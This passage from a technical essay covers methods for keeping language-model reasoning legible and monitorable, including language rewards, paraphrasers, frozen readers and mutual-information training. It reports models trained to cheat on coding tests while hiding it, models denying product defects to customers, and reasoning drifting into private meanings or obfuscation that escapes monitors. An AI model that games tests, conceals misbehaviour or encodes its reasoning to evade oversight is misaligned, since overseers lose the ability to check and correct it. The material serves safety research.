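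A model can also satisfy a language detector without writing well. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that a reward based on such a detector largely worked when researchers used it with ordinary rewards. When they added a reward from a stronger model that judged the reasoning, the trained model often produced poor text full of English and Chinese words, with just enough of the target language to pass. Detectors of this kind also don't respond to meaning, so "Three lanterns gather thirty-six" counts as 100% English.

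### Readable examples and filtered text

nostalgebraist's explanation for legible reasoning suggests a cheaper method, which is to begin reinforcement learning with a model that already reasons readably. DeepSeek estimates that creating the worked examples for R1 took 5,000 chip-hours, or about $10,000. Training R1-Zero and R1 and creating those examples cost $294,000 in all, not counting the original training of V3.

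DeepSeek's test of the language reward suggests that starting with readable reasoning may not be enough to keep it readable. The 7-billion-parameter model learned from the same starting examples as R1, but still began to mix languages during reinforcement learning. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* also identifies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the main trigger for mixing. These results show that training can change how a readable model writes, but they don't refute nostalgebraist, because a mixture of two major languages is still close to ordinary human writing.

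Filtering is meant to stop those habits from passing to the next model. Before training a new model on its predecessor's reasoning, developers could grade that reasoning for legibility and discard the odd passages. At the screening price assumed earlier, grading 100,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each would cost $200.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether filtering strange reasoning out of training data works. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of how developers train open models, calls today's mostly readable reasoning a "happy accident" and recommends watching those practices closely. Filtering would probably work best on obvious oddities, such as o3's repetitions. But if nearly every transcript contains some, a strict filter would leave little to train on, and might remove the hardest problems first. It would also keep "Redwood wrote this test",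 because the sentence looks normal. A developer could replace words like "Redwood" with plain equivalents, but only after someone had worked out what they meant.

The filter should discard text only if it is illegible. If it also discards passages that mention cheating, the next model will learn from examples that never mention it.

### Readers that cannot learn the new language

The KL penalty protects grammar better than meaning, and many training methods now omit it. Schulz collects several proposals that instead make the model's success depend on a frozen reader, which is a second model whose weights stay fixed during training.

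In the simplest version, a frozen model paraphrases the chain of thought before the trained model uses it to answer. In the earlier egg example, the plain and odd wordings both succeeded 80% of the time. If the paraphraser misreads the odd wording a quarter of the time, and each misreading leads to a wrong answer, the odd wording succeeds only 60% of the time. If each round of training then scales the wordings' shares in proportion to their success rates, the odd wording falls from 10% of attempts to about 0.6% after ten rounds.

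This pressure affects only wordings that the paraphraser misreads. The paraphraser would probably keep a name such as "Redwood", so the trained model could go on using it with a private meaning.

Having a frozen model continue the reasoning is a stricter test. In a design by Biddulph that Schulz calls incremental steering, the trained model starts a chain of thought and a frozen model takes over at a random point. Training adjusts only the last step before the handover, so it rewards steps that the frozen model can use. If that step uses "Redwood" in another sense and the frozen model interprets it as the organisation, the rest of the reasoning may go wrong. Schulz also proposes a design in which a frozen copy reads the text in parallel and the trained model has to work from the copy's stored calculations instead of its own.

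These methods use more computing. Rewriting every chain of thought at full length with a paraphraser as large as the trained model would roughly double the computing needed to generate the reasoning. Frozen readers can also prevent useful changes, since the trained model can't benefit from a notation or an idea that the reader can't interpret. Schulz expects incremental steering to limit compression and perhaps to impair learning. When he wrote in October 2025, nobody had implemented incremental steering, and few of the other techniques had been tested.

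With enough training, a model may also adapt to one paraphraser. Schulz therefore suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying with a very different one. If accuracy doesn't drop after the change, the reasoning probably doesn't depend on wording that only the model and the first paraphraser handle correctly.

### A reward for informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for helping to predict the model's output. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output. The quantity they try to increase is the conditional mutual information:

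I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

H measures uncertainty in bits, as it did for Shannon's keys. The first term is a reader's uncertainty about the output given only the prompt, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the reader also has the chain of thought. The difference is how much the chain of thought reveals about the output.

To estimate it, the researchers have the model attempt each prompt n times. They then calculate how probable each output would be after its own chain of thought, and how probable it would be on average after all n of them:

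reward for attempt i = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [ ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln( average over k of π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

Here π is the probability that the model assigns. Suppose a model tries the egg problem twice and answers 31 the first time and 30 the second. If its first chain of thought gives 31 a probability of 90% and its second gives it 10%, the average is 50%, and the first attempt earns a reward of ln(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.59. If both chains of thought were vague and left 31 at 50%, the reward would be ln(0.5 / 0.5), or zero.

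Training caps this reward within each group of attempts, so the most informative quarter get no extra reward for being even more informative. This focuses training on making uninformative chains of thought reveal more.

A second part of the method limits how far the model can change the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. The measure is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = Σ (new probability² / old probability) − 1

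If a chain of thought used to lead to answer A 90% of the time and B 10%, a change to 85% and 15% gives a divergence of 0.03, and a change to 50% and 50% gives 1.78. The main experiments allowed an average divergence of 0.4 to 1. An ordinary KL penalty discourages the model from choosing different words, but this penalty discourages it from doing something different after the same words, so it is better suited to semantic drift.

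### Three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor. They had trained the first, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, with a length penalty until its reasoning on science questions left out many steps. They had trained the second, Qwen2.5-7B, on programming tasks until it usually cheated on the tests and rarely revealed this in its reasoning. The third, another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, had learned from artificial documents to conceal product defects from customers.

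| Damaged model | Measure | Damaged | After the new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened reasoning | Monitorability score out of 4 (3.79 before the damage) | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Cheating programmer | Runs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating programmer | Cheating runs that a monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Cheating programmer | False alarms on other runs | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer service | Defects that the model denies | 55.6% | 24.5% |
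| Customer service | Denials that a monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

For the cheating programmer, g-mean² rose from about 0.01 to 0.36, a large improvement, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Much of the benefit came from a change in behaviour, as the model switched to reasoning that already led it to write correct programs.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain most of these gains. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded the programmer for writing more, until its reasoning was about as long as under the new method, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. But for the model with shortened reasoning, a plain length reward was competitive with the new method.

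The method also helped an undamaged model. A monitor read part of the model's reasoning about a harmful request and predicted whether the reply would be safe. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe replies) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. It rose by 5.3 points on each of two other sets.

None of these experiments involved a foreign language or an invented encoding. Anwar and colleagues list three ways monitoring can fail: the text may lack the information, the text may be illegible, or the monitor may misjudge clear text. Their method targets missing information, and they leave the other two to further work. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient,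 since a monitor may be unable to extract the information the text contains.

In this method the model calculates how informative its own reasoning is, so reasoning in Welsh, or in a code the model reads fluently, could earn the full reward. The χ² limit discourages new private meanings, but it measures change from the start of this stage of training. If "scoreboard" already means a grader by then, the limit will tend to preserve that meaning. To avoid this, a developer would have to apply the method before the drift begins or measure change from an earlier copy of the model. The paper tests neither option on drifted language.

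### The risk of text that reads well and informs less

The main objection to rewarding readable text is that it may become more pleasant to read but less useful to a monitor. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that training a model to satisfy a monitor of its reasoning can remove the signs of misbehaviour without stopping it (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*).

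Whether this applies to a readability reward depends on what the reward measures. A language detector gives the model no incentive to leave out "I will falsify the log", because it scores that sentence the same as "I will check the log". A judge that rates whether reasoning looks sensible or honest does create that incentive. A general legibility grader falls between the two, because it may score a tidy derivation higher than a frank but tangled discussion of whether to cheat. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that monitorability declined in some past experiments, while in others reasoning stayed legible under pressure, and proposes a way to predict which will happen.

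Another reply is that avoiding direct rewards or penalties on the reasoning doesn't guarantee safety either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that training can make reasoning less informative even if the rewards depend only on outputs. It also presents two countermeasures that improved both monitorability and task performance.

In a December post about their method, Bakker and Anwar argue that it avoids the problem because no monitor takes part in the training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The results are consistent with this, since monitors caught more misbehaviour afterwards, and the model with shortened reasoning did not become meaningfully better at controlling its chain of thought on request. But the paper leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or a deliberate attempt at evasion.

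The objection is therefore serious for rewards that judge the content of the reasoning, but much weaker for DeepSeek's language reward, whose main fault is that it does not address semantic drift.

### What readability has cost so far

Sullivan and Koller proved that a limit on drift always lowers the highest possible reward, but the reduction can be too small to notice. The measured reduction varies with the method.

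| Method | Model | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Language-consistency reward | DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model | Mathematics about the same, coding slightly worse |
| Forcing one language while the model writes | Models that mix English and Chinese | Significantly worse on competition mathematics |
| Mutual-information training, undamaged start | GPT-OSS-120B | Science −0.8 points, general knowledge +0.4, competition mathematics +2.9 |
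| Mutual-information training, shortened reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | Science +2.3 points, general knowledge +1.2, competition mathematics +5.4 |

The 2.9-point gain in mathematics is fewer than two of the 60 problems, so the third row is best read as no clear change. The second row is the main evidence of a real loss in performance. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* urges caution about rigid language rules because of that result, but the models it tested had already learned to mix languages. A model trained with a language reward has time to learn to reason well in one language, which may be why DeepSeek measured a smaller loss.

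For the model with shortened reasoning, the χ² limit protected performance during mutual-information training by keeping the model close to the original. With the limit, the model got 46.6% of the science questions right after training. Without it, the model got 27.4% right, and its reasoning was almost four times as long.

Readable reasoning can also require more tokens. The length penalty had cut the typical chain of thought on science questions from 681 tokens to 230, and the new training raised it to about 310, which is about a third longer than the shortened version but less than half the original length. The penalty had also lowered the model's score on competition mathematics from 77.9% to 58.8%.

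Performance and monitorability sometimes conflict, as they did when Xiong and colleagues allowed longer reasoning during training. All the models in the table are also well below the frontier and work on problems that people know how to solve. The performance loss from keeping reasoning readable could grow once models reason best with concepts that people lack, as Schulz warns. The evidence so far suggests that the loss is small for current models on familiar tasks. A developer could reasonably accept it, even though translating only the odd-looking text takes little compute, because translation can fail and readable text doesn't need it.

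### What developers have promised

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, gives the most specific industry guidance. In its issue brief on monitorability, it asks developers to create standard tests of how clear, coherent and faithful a model's reasoning is, and to publish the results where appropriate. It also advises them to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and to prefer designs that need written reasoning for long problems. For example, a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but makes its reasoning much less legible.

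These recommendations are qualified. Two apply only "all else equal", the brief says other considerations may override several of them, and it sets no minimum score. It also declines to recommend that developers publish their models' internal reasoning, because public attention could push them to clean it up.

OpenAI has gone further in measuring monitorability, and in April 2026 it released most of its tests and the code for its metric. Wang, Low and colleagues, writing for the company in November, call monitorability central to its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes the chain of thought as a private space in which reinforcement learning teaches the model that it won't be punished for what it thinks.

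OpenAI is less sure that it can preserve monitorability. In its system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company writes, "We remain committed to maintaining monitorability". It promises to work on training that encourages monitorability without encouraging concealment, and on reversing the rise in CoT controllability, but admits "real uncertainty" about whether these efforts will succeed. If monitorability declines in later models as it did in Astra, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

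Outside the companies, *Astra is hard to monitor* warns that developers may abandon monitorability if they believe a competitor already has. It supports binding rules if nothing else prevents this. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) cite this year's incidents with rogue agents to argue that developers must not make AI harder to scrutinise in order to make it more capable.

These proposals mostly concern monitorability in general, and a model can become harder to monitor without any change of language. Davies and Bearman's proposed legibility scores are more directly relevant, since they would show when a model's reasoning became harder to read. But a model could also get a good score by being trained on the score. To interpret a good score, outsiders would need to know whether any reward had depended on the text of the reasoning, deliberately or by accident, and they don't know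 this about Claude.
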